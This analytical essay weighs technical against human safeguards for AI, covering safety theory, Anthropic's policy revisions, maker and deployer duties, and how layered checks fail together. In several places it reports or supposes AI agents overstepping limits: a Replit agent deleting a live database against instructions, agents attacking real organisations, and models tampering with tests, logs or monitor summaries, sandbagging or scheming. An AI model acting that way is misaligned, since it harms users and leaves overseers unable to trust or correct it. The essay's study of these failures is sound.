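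Nancy Leveson builds on Rasmussen's approach and treats safety as a problem of control, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Each dangerous process needs a person or system to keep it within limits, and that controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate picture of how the process works. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready could act, but his picture of the system was wrong. The same analysis applies at higher levels. The people who tested Patriot knew that it confused aircraft with missiles, but nobody with the power to correct the software or the training acted on that knowledge.

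Leveson argues that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, as the 737 MAX showed. An analyst using her approach therefore checks whether something enforces each limit and whether anybody would notice if that enforcement stopped, without ranking technical safeguards above human ones or the reverse. This is useful for finding gaps, but her approach is harder to test than Perrow's theory, because an investigator can find a missing control after almost any accident.

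The theories lead to different expectations about the two kinds of safeguard:

| Theory | What training can do | What an added technical safeguard does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Little against combinations that nobody foresaw | Stops known failures but makes the system more complex |
| High reliability | A great deal, if it is continuous and realistic | Provides a useful backup while people stay wary |
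| Drift | Helps until pressure of work wears it away | Adds a margin that people gradually use up |
| Safety as control | Helps if it corrects people's picture of the system | Helps if it enforces the right limit and shows when it has failed |
| Software development | Little against a fault in the design | Works better if users help to design it from the start |

None of these theories supports relying on a technical safeguard and then forgetting about it. Perrow's comes closest to implying that training can't help either, and he concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. For an AI system, a less drastic response would be to loosen the coupling. If an agent must wait an hour before replacing a dosing table, people have time to notice a problem that no one predicted.

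### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers face the pressures that Rasmussen described, and they set many of their own safety limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy, first published in September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained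 the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. The promise doesn't cover a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds that were supposed to trigger stricter safeguards turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that does not establish that they are dangerous, and slower studies finish after more powerful models have come out.
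- Governments have acted slowly, and the political climate has turned against regulation.
- One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has judged that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

These rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic reasons that if one company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 4.9%, and a pause by one company would lower it to about 3.9%. That reduction would be worthwhile unless the pause made the other four more dangerous. Anthropic thinks it could, but says this situation has not yet arisen.

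The argument is reasonable for one company, but if every company makes it, nobody pauses. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and now publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans. It also says that outside bodies should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is cautiously favourable about the revised policy. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain promises it would not follow. It also values the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess its models every three to six months, although these still depend largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI's main worry is that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

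There is a good case for calling the change drift. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. So Anthropic replaced the limit as its models approached it. It also made smaller changes. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand. In July 2026 it stopped promising to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change, but drift usually happens through steps that each look sensible.

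On the other hand, Rasmussen was describing a process that nobody notices, whereas Anthropic announced these changes and keeps a public log of them. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its formal commitments don't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work in the summer of 2026, but only after their agents had attacked real organisations. An earlier pause would have required somebody to stop profitable work because of a risk that had not yet caused visible harm, which is what the original pledge was for.

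Leveson's questions point to a weakness in both the old policy and the new one. Anthropic sets the limit, measures how close its models are to it, and decides whether to stop. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgement on a Risk Report. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that competitors are already creating. This is a real check, but the members of the board and the Trust belong to the same organisation and depend mostly on the same information. The new policy requires an outside review only when a report covers the most capable models and its public version leaves out important information.

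## How responsibility is divided between makers and users

Anthropic sets limits for its own models, but a hospital or bank that buys access to Claude decides what the model may change and who checks its work. People disagree about whether to concentrate safety effort in the few companies that make AI models or to put much more of it in the organisations that use them.

This disagreement is easy to confuse with the one between technical and human safeguards. Makers and deployers can each use both kinds, and so can outsiders:

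| | Technical safeguard | Human safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Trained refusal | Staff who review flagged accounts |
| Deployer | Read-only account for an agent | Second pharmacist who approves a dosing table |
| Outsider | Email filter that blocks harmful links | DNA supplier's staff who check a customer |

Somebody could therefore put all their trust in software and still hold the hospital mainly responsible, because the hospital sets the agent's permissions.

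### The case for safety staff wherever AI is used

One view is that every organisation relying on AI needs its own people with the skill and authority to keep it safe. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety exists only in operation, when a system meets real data, users and equipment.
2. Organisations under pressure drift towards unsafe habits, and only people on the spot can see it happening.
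3. Risk spreads between organisations that share models, suppliers and data, so nobody can manage it only at the source.
4. A model's risk depends on what people use it for.

The premise about operation comes from Leveson's work on safety as control. Oliver Sourbut, who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, applies her approach to AI in an essay that shares its title with her book, *Engineering a Safer World*. His first lesson is that "safety is a system property". If an agent drops a decimal point, the error is harmless in a test folder but can do great harm on a hospital ward, and the agent's maker can't test for that difference without knowing how each hospital has set it up. But the word "only" makes the premise too strong, because a maker can measure in its own laboratory whether a model will explain how to produce nerve gas, and the result matters wherever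 people use the model.

Rasmussen's account of drift supports the second premise. A maker might see the pharmacist's requests to the agent, but it can't see that she has stopped recalculating doses. Her colleagues can see this, although they may have picked up the same habit. A local safety specialist would therefore need the authority to stop the agent and some independence from the ward.

To explain how risk spreads, supporters borrow a result from economics. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that a densely connected financial network absorbs small shocks well but passes on large ones. The comparison with AI is loose, because banks pass losses to each other through debts, whereas hospitals that share a model may all have the same fault from the start. A shared fault is still dangerous because it can make every hospital fail at once. Suppose 300 hospitals use separate systems,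 each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. On average, three will fail each year. If they all use one model with a 1% chance of a serious fault in a year, the average is still three, but there is a 1% chance that all 300 fail together.

Local checks would reduce the harm from a fault shared by 300 hospitals. If each hospital had an independent 90% chance of catching the error, patients would be harmed in about 30 of them. But nobody would be harmed if the maker found and fixed the fault before release. The risk of shared faults therefore supports the maker's role at least as strongly as the deployer's.

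The most convincing premise is that a model's risk depends on how it is used. The same model carries little risk when it drafts a bank's newsletter and much more when it decides who gets a loan. In a 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a military example in which a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A commander in Europe could not learn of this weakness from good test results in Texas.

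When an AI agent causes an accident, it can be hard to say whose expertise was missing. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, destroying records on more than 1,200 executives. The user had told it to change nothing without permission. An engineer experienced with agents might have kept it away from the live database instead of relying on an instruction. However, Replit then separated live and development databases, which protected its other customers too. Many AI products have a company like Replit between the model's maker and the final user, so responsibility may have to be split more than two ways.

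Some survey evidence suggests that local oversight helps organisations find problems. The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 business decision-makers in 2026. Of the organisations running AI agents that communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back, as had 81% of those with the most mature oversight. Better monitoring may well reveal failures that other organisations miss, but organisations with mature oversight may also run more agents and so have more failures to find.

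Hiring someone with "AI" in their title won't necessarily supply the missing skill. In a 2025 survey by the privacy association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, about half of AI governance professionals worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They may write good policies, but clear instructions don't always prevent accidents, as the Replit accident showed.

### Do cloud computing and banking offer a model?

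Supporters of local responsibility often point to older industries such as cloud computing, where suppliers and customers follow a "shared responsibility" model. The supplier secures its buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and permissions. A customer can pay someone else to manage a risk but remains accountable for it.

Dividing responsibility between supplier and customer works well for an agent's permissions. A cloud supplier can't know whether a customer's agent needs to delete databases, so the customer has to decide. The division works less well for the model's behaviour, which a customer can influence but not fix. When Anthropic's models attacked real organisations, the open internet connection and the models' recklessness both contributed, and the two causes could not have been neatly divided between supplier and customer.

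Shared responsibility hasn't made cloud computing safe. Companies typically employ 1 to 1.5 security specialists per 100 staff, and attackers still break in regularly. Those specialists may also not know how to judge, for example, whether a medical model treats one group of patients worse than another.

Banking once had a more direct precedent. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which called on banks to manage the risk that a model was wrong or misused, even if an outside supplier had built it. Informed people who had not built the model were to question it, a practice the guidance called "effective challenge". Banks had to check a model more thoroughly the more they relied on it.

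On 17 April 2026, regulators withdrew SR 11-7, which people still cite as a template for AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it and is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the OCC's bulletin excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The consultancy Protiviti reports that the regulators have promised a separate request for information on AI models.

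The principle that a bank should check what it uses can still hold after the withdrawal. But the best-known banking precedent no longer exists in its old form, and its successor leaves out the systems it was supposed to be a precedent for. The old methods also may not transfer easily to agents. A credit model takes a fixed set of facts and produces a number, which the bank can later compare with who repaid. An agent can receive any text and take thousands of different actions, and the bank may have no record of what the right actions would have been.

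The argument for local responsibility also has an exception for misuse that could kill large numbers of people. No hospital or bank can stop a man with his own chatbot account from asking for help with a pathogen, and nobody can reverse the deaths afterwards. Preventing such misuse has to depend mainly on the maker's refusals, tests for dangerous abilities and attack testing. These cases are a small share of what people do with AI, but they matter greatly for preventing catastrophes because the user is trying to cause one.

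### Misuse that the model can't recognise

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that makers can prevent most misuse through the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare making a model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things.

A phishing email may say only that a project is due and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails as well. Disinformation raises the same problem, because an attacker can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterward.

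Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use the model's output. Email filters and lists of harmful websites stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most of these defences are technical, so the argument gives little support for relying on user training instead.

Their biological example is less persuasive. They argue that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering before anyone could be sure it wouldn't help a bioterrorist. That may be true, but a safeguard can be useful without providing certainty. Anthropic's later classifiers made attacks much harder while refusing very little real traffic, though biologists may receive a disproportionate share of the refusals.

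Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in several ways. They accept that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also give makers the important job of looking through past use for signs of abuse, because an account's whole history reveals more than a single request.

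In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that some protections belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place of use, and that blanket statements for or against either don't help. This is a fair correction to the essay's title, though Narayanan and Kapoor's detailed position is closer to Cullen's than the title suggests.

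They also see a problem with leaving the testing to makers. A company that finds its model giving dangerous answers can often fix the model and avoid bad publicity. If it finds instead that attackers can combine many harmless answers into a serious attack, it may have no fix, and would then have to either hold the model back or admit that it is releasing a tool for attackers. This gives companies a reason not to look for such attacks. They therefore want outside testers to lead this work and to use it as an early warning for defenders.

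Their later work focuses more on preparing society for attacks. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting what makers may release relies on a single barrier, which open-weight models get around within a few months. They would rather pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

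Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have long searched at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, with the advantage of full access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

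The comparison fits software much better than biology. A company can send a repair for a software flaw to millions of computers in days, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. Resilience also requires many institutions to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this. If hospitals and power companies remain poorly defended, a few months' delay by the makers becomes more valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, so it is compatible with building resilience.

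### What makers can do better

Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so a regulator could inspect all of them, but it could not inspect every organisation that uses their products. The makers also have the weights, the training data and the computers needed to study a model's inner workings or retrain it. A hospital that discovers a dangerous behaviour in a model can work around it or stop using the model, but it usually can't remove the behaviour.

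Makers can also see patterns across customers. If an attacker sends one suspicious request through each of 14 companies' chatbots, none of the companies has much reason to worry. A maker that serves all 14 might notice the connection. It can't see these patterns when people download a model, and may not see them when customers reach the model through another company's cloud.

The maker's greatest advantage is that a single repair can reach every user, as Tesla's update to Autopilot showed. But central control also spreads mistakes, as when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update through a channel meant to protect its customers' computers. An update meant to fix every hospital's agent overnight could instead break them all, so deployers need a way to delay or reverse it.

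When discussing who should monitor misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that places responsibility on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If 10,000 organisations each needed half of one specialist's time to guard against a fault in a model, they would need 5,000 specialists in total, while the maker might repair the fault with a team of 20. But that team could not learn which infusion pumps each hospital uses, which a local pharmacist already knows. Under this principle, the maker is responsible for the fault in the model and each hospital is responsible for its own pumps.

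Supporters of local expertise argue that paid positions are scarce, not specialists. They point out that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepts only about 4% to 7% of applicants. These figures show that many people want to do this work, but not how many of the rejected applicants could do it well.

### Why product tests can't justify release

A maker might accept most of the responsibility and try to meet it by testing its model thoroughly. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case object to this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They argue that tests of the product cannot by themselves justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm, and describe four ways in which such a justification can fail:

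- The maker may change the model after testing it. Results for one version don't guarantee anything about the next, unless somebody controls the changes and repeats the tests.
- The tests may be faulty. A model used inside the company might even tamper with the code that tests it, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability.
- The company may later weaken its oversight to save money or keep up with competitors. A test score can't stop it, but a person with the power to veto a release might.
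- The people who produce the evidence may lack the necessary skills, or may work in a company where nobody wants to report bad news.

The reviewers add that safety engineers usually want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 95 years of running one trial per second without a single failure.

The reviewers' objection seems right, but most of the missing evidence concerns the maker's own organisation, so the objection doesn't mainly support shifting responsibility to users. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to make a real decision or had published it as research, which doesn't need to meet the standard for a release.

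A safety case has to say who will use the model. Google DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. The same model could do far more damage if all of Google used it. Test scores can't determine how widely the company will use the model or what it will let the model change.

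Reviews of an organisation can also fail. Boeing worked under a detailed system of outside approval, but the regulator still accepted Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots. Evidence about a company's procedures is needed alongside product tests, but it should be treated with the same scepticism.

### How European law splits the duty

The European Union's AI Act explicitly divides responsibility. It calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider". This may be the maker of the underlying model or a company that builds a product on it. Most of the duties below apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, select job candidates or manage critical infrastructure.

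| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as adopted in 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take steps to give staff enough knowledge of AI for their work |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 25 | Anyone who rebrands a high-risk system, substantially changes it, or turns another system to a high-risk use | Take on the provider's duties |
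| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent, trained people with authority to oversee the system; monitor it; keep its logs |

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act depend on each other. The provider has to build a way to stop the system, and the deployer has to give somebody the time and authority to use it. Article 14 also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Even a well-trained clerk can't oversee a system without being able to see what it is doing, or make use of a clear display when a manager expects a decision every ten seconds.

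Article 25 of the EU AI Act settles who is responsible when one company puts another's AI system to a high-risk use. Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants. Without the rule, the chatbot's maker could say that it never meant the product for lending, and the bank could say that it had only bought a tool. Under the Act, the bank becomes the provider, the party with the main legal duties. The original maker must then cooperate and supply technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A maker can therefore reduce its duties by writing a restriction into its terms, which may leave the bank responsible for a model it can't inspect.

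These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until the duties apply, a European bank has to decide for itself how far to follow Articles 14 and 26.

Article 4 took effect earlier, in February 2025, and required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but it did not prescribe a course or a test. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy, so an employer's current duty to its staff depends on the amended wording. Even the original version guaranteed little, because an employer could meet it with a lecture that did not help staff catch errors.

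### Military rules for weapons and the people who use them

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, also covers both autonomous weapons and the people who use them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but it does require realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and suitable training and doctrine. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

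The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says that states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand what the systems can and can't do. The training should help them make judgements that suit the circumstances and reduce the risk of automation bias. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't say how to check that the training works.

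Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to place more responsibility on the makers of military AI. It calls the systems' brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that a military can do little to improve human oversight once a system is in service. It would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before they could win a contract.

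The group also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. This would prevent some automatic attacks, but five seconds is very little time to discover a mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute and still trusted the wrong identification. The proposal makes more sense alongside the rules on design, since a person can use a short delay only if the screen shows what is uncertain.

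### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should limit the military's use of AI. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon wanted a contract that preserved the technology's full capabilities, while Anthropic wanted to keep certain safety guardrails. The group cites press reports that American forces used Claude in a raid in Venezuela and, through a targeting system called Maven, in the war with Iran. NBC News reported on 9 March that Anthropic had sued the Trump administration. The government had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI companies.

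A good argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know how their products fail. If tests show that a model often mistakes buses for military trucks, its supplier has as much reason to forbid unsupervised targeting as an aircraft manufacturer has to set a maximum speed. The military may also relax its own rules when commanders want to move faster. The US Army once told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode and later made it the default. A supplier outside the chain of command could keep a limit that officers were under pressure to drop.

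The first argument for leaving limits to the military is that commanders and elected officials answer for the use of force in a way that a company's executives don't. The supplier also can't see the circumstances in which its model is used. A model that refuses a request during a missile attack could lead to deaths, just as the ban on Patriot crews firing without permission left troops on the ground less protected. If the armed forces buy from several companies, each with its own restrictions, officers might not know what their tools will do in an emergency. A supplier might also change its terms after the military has come to depend on its product.

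A limit written into a contract is a human safeguard, since it works only if officers follow it and somebody notices when they don't. A limit built into the product, such as a trained refusal or a missing feature, works without their cooperation. That makes it more reliable as protection, but also more troubling to anyone who thinks the government should decide which uses to allow.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if they separate limits based on a system's reliability from limits based on whether a use is acceptable. The supplier and the military could test together whether a model can tell a bus from a truck. If it fails, the limit belongs in both the product and the military's rules. Whether a government should use a reliable system to watch its own citizens is a political question, and a legislature has a better claim to answer it than a company or a general. Until legislators do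 so, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks from outside the armed forces, though it will achieve little if a competitor will sell the same capability without the limit.

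## How technical and human safeguards combine

If a product blocks something that the rules for using it also forbid, both safeguards have to fail before harm occurs. The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. The holes in each slice are the cases that safeguard misses, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws, but that layering them can give much stronger protection. Layering helps less the more often the safeguards miss the same cases.

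### The arithmetic of two layers

For two safeguards A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose the hospital's software misses 1% of harmful actions, and the second pharmacist would miss 10% if she worked alone. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, she misses 10% of the harmful actions it lets through, so 0.1% of all harmful actions reach the wards. If she misses 60% of those it lets through, 0.6% reach the wards.

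Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates works only if the layers fail independently, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which also states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The lower figure is easier to calculate because it requires only each safeguard's own record. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much independence can matter. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

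The pharmacist doesn't have to be careless for her miss rate to rise from 10% to about 60%. Some harmful actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Suppose that of 10,000 harmful actions, 1,000 look routine and the rest are plainly wrong:

| | Look routine (1,000) | Plainly wrong (9,000) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Pharmacist would miss, working alone | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |
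| Both miss | about 58 | fewer than 1 | about 59 |

The software still misses 1% overall and the pharmacist misses 10%, and neither influences the other. But most of the actions the software misses look routine, and the pharmacist is bad at spotting those too.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula:

P(both miss) = average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance

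The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. In the example it is about 0.49 percentage points, nearly five times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the rates. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same problem in software decades ago. They tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The covariance can also be negative. If engineers choose two methods because each is good where the other is weak, the pair can miss fewer cases than if they failed independently.

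### What researchers have measured

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks failed together on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, they would have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%, because the second judge missed about half of the actions the first one missed. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

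This is good evidence for combining safeguards of different kinds, although the 1.3% is based on only seven joint misses. Nobody in the test was trying to defeat the checks, and the rules alone missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one collection they had not been written for. Yang also found that adding a set of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through, so someone comparing products by their separate scores would have expected an improvement that the whole system didn't get.

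*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that methods such as safety training may reduce a model's weaknesses, but the model is still only one layer of protection. It also advises against using a model to guard itself, since a trick that works on the model may also work on its guard.

In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the dangerous commands that fooled the classifier seem to have fooled people even more often than the rest did, though a person might appear to be the most different kind of check available. Testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. Chance would not usually produce a gap that large.

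How the employer arranges the work also matters. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the AI's conclusion before forming a view no longer judges it independently. Two companies that check each other's work may not be independent either if both rely on the same AI model.

Some software checks can't be evaluated without knowing how people will respond to them. One of Yang's judges answered 47 of the 560 harmful actions with "review", meaning that a person should decide. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those answers counted as successes. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about 6 of the 47, though people might do better if each request came with a warning.

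### How one safeguard can weaken another

A good filter can make the person reviewing what gets past it less vigilant, because of automation bias. Suppose a hospital's filter misses 10% of harmful actions, and a reviewer who sees them often misses 10% of those, so 1% get through. The hospital then buys a filter that misses only 2%, but the reviewer now sees harmful actions so rarely that she misses 60% of the ones that reach her. The total rises to 1.2%, so the hospital is slightly less safe even though the new filter misses only a fifth as many. If the new filter missed only 1% and the reviewer still missed 60% of those, the total would be 0.6%, and the filter would be worth buying. It is probably unusual for a better filter to reduce safety, since decision support usually helps overall, but the hospital can't rule it out by testing the filter alone.

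Bad management can weaken technical and human safeguards at the same time. Before a deadline, an engineer may grant an agent broad permissions to save time, and the reviewer may skim its requests for the same reason. Before the Kiro outage, one AWS decision about how to treat the agent had loosened both its permissions and the approval rule, so the two safeguards were not independent.

An AI working against its operators could weaken both kinds of safeguard. It might tamper with the logs that a monitor reads, write a reassuring summary for the reviewer, or plant a flaw in any safety software the company lets it write. Average miss rates are a poor guide to this risk, because an agent that can probe the checks will look for actions that all of them miss. An AI that is merely mistaken can also mislead its monitor, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests when it claimed to be in a simulation.

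### Weaknesses that alignment methods share

Dung and Mai looked for common weaknesses among seven methods of making AI act on human goals. They asked whether each method would be likely to fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or an AI that learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

The three cheapest methods share most of their weaknesses. In one, people score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In another, an AI does the scoring. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three depend on answers being much easier to judge than to produce, and could fail if the model only pretends to have learned.

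Two quite different methods, debate and representation engineering, looked more promising together. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose an AI that is faking. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model linked to traits such as honesty, and adjust them. Between them, these methods avoid almost all the conditions on the list, though nobody has shown that they work well together.

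The methods with the fewest shared weaknesses also tend to reduce performance the most. A company racing its competitors will therefore be tempted to combine methods that preserve performance but fail under the same conditions, and it could still truthfully report that it uses several layers. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It counts the conditions under which a method might fail without estimating how likely they are, and its text and summary table are inconsistent on a few entries. It is more useful as a warning against judging safety by the number of layers than as a guide to choosing methods.

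### A million deployers

Safeguards that depend on the user have to work in a very large number of places. Suppose a million organisations use AI, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Almost every organisation would have a spotless record, and a catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

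The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 990,000 of the organisations are careful and each has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other 10,000 each have a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 64%. Training that made the careful organisations perfect would lower it by less than half a percentage point. Protection that needs every user to be competent is limited by the least competent users, who may also be the least likely to attend training.

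A safeguard that the maker builds in reaches every user. If it prevented 99% of these catastrophes, the yearly chance in the first example would fall from 63% to about 1%. But any fault in the safeguard would also affect every user. If there were also a 1% chance each year that it stopped working for everybody, the total would be about 1.6%, still far below 63%. A large part of that 1.6% would come from the one shared fault.

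The argument's weak point is its assumption that all million organisations are dangerous. A florist whose chatbot answers delivery questions can't cause a catastrophe, however careless she is. Hospital chains, banks and power companies might, but there are far fewer of them, and regulators already inspect many. If only 1,000 organisations each carried a one-in-a-million yearly risk, the chance of a catastrophe in any year would be about 0.1%. The argument is therefore very strong against relying on user training to prevent misuse, since any of hundreds of millions of users could be the attacker. It is much weaker for accidents, because it may be feasible to train the staff of the organisations where an accident could be catastrophic.

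### The hierarchy of controls

Specialists in workplace safety usually rank protections by how little they depend on people's behaviour. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses five levels, from most to least reliable:

| Level | In a workshop | Rough equivalent for the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic solvent | Don't automate the dosing tables |
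| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Use a fixed conversion program instead of an agent |
| Engineering controls | Install an extractor hood | Give the agent an account that can't change live tables |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and limit their exposure | Train pharmacists and require a second one's approval |
| Personal protective equipment | Give staff respirators | Have nurses check each dose at the bedside |

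Product safety has a similar ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a 2014 guide from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Safe design comes first because it is likely to stay safe, while guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

This is the best general argument for putting technical safeguards ahead of training. It fits the Therac-25 accidents well but is harder to apply to AI.

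A protection built into an AI model isn't necessarily dependable. For example, a jailbreak can get around a trained refusal. Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closer to safe design. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports evidence that this can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering, but that it doesn't work for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers therefore have to test each measure, because they can't tell from its place in the hierarchy how well it will perform.

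Eliminating a hazard may also eliminate a benefit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of nuclear power, where a plant cannot run without some risk of a radioactive spill. With AI, the knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen. In such cases, developers have to reduce the risk and decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported reducing the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Even at the lower rate, a company running tens of thousands of agents could see many cases.

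The hierarchy is also designed for known hazards, since nobody can fit a guard against an unknown one. The people who find new hazards are often those near the bottom of the table, like the physicist and operator in Tyler who worked out how to reproduce the Therac-25's fault.

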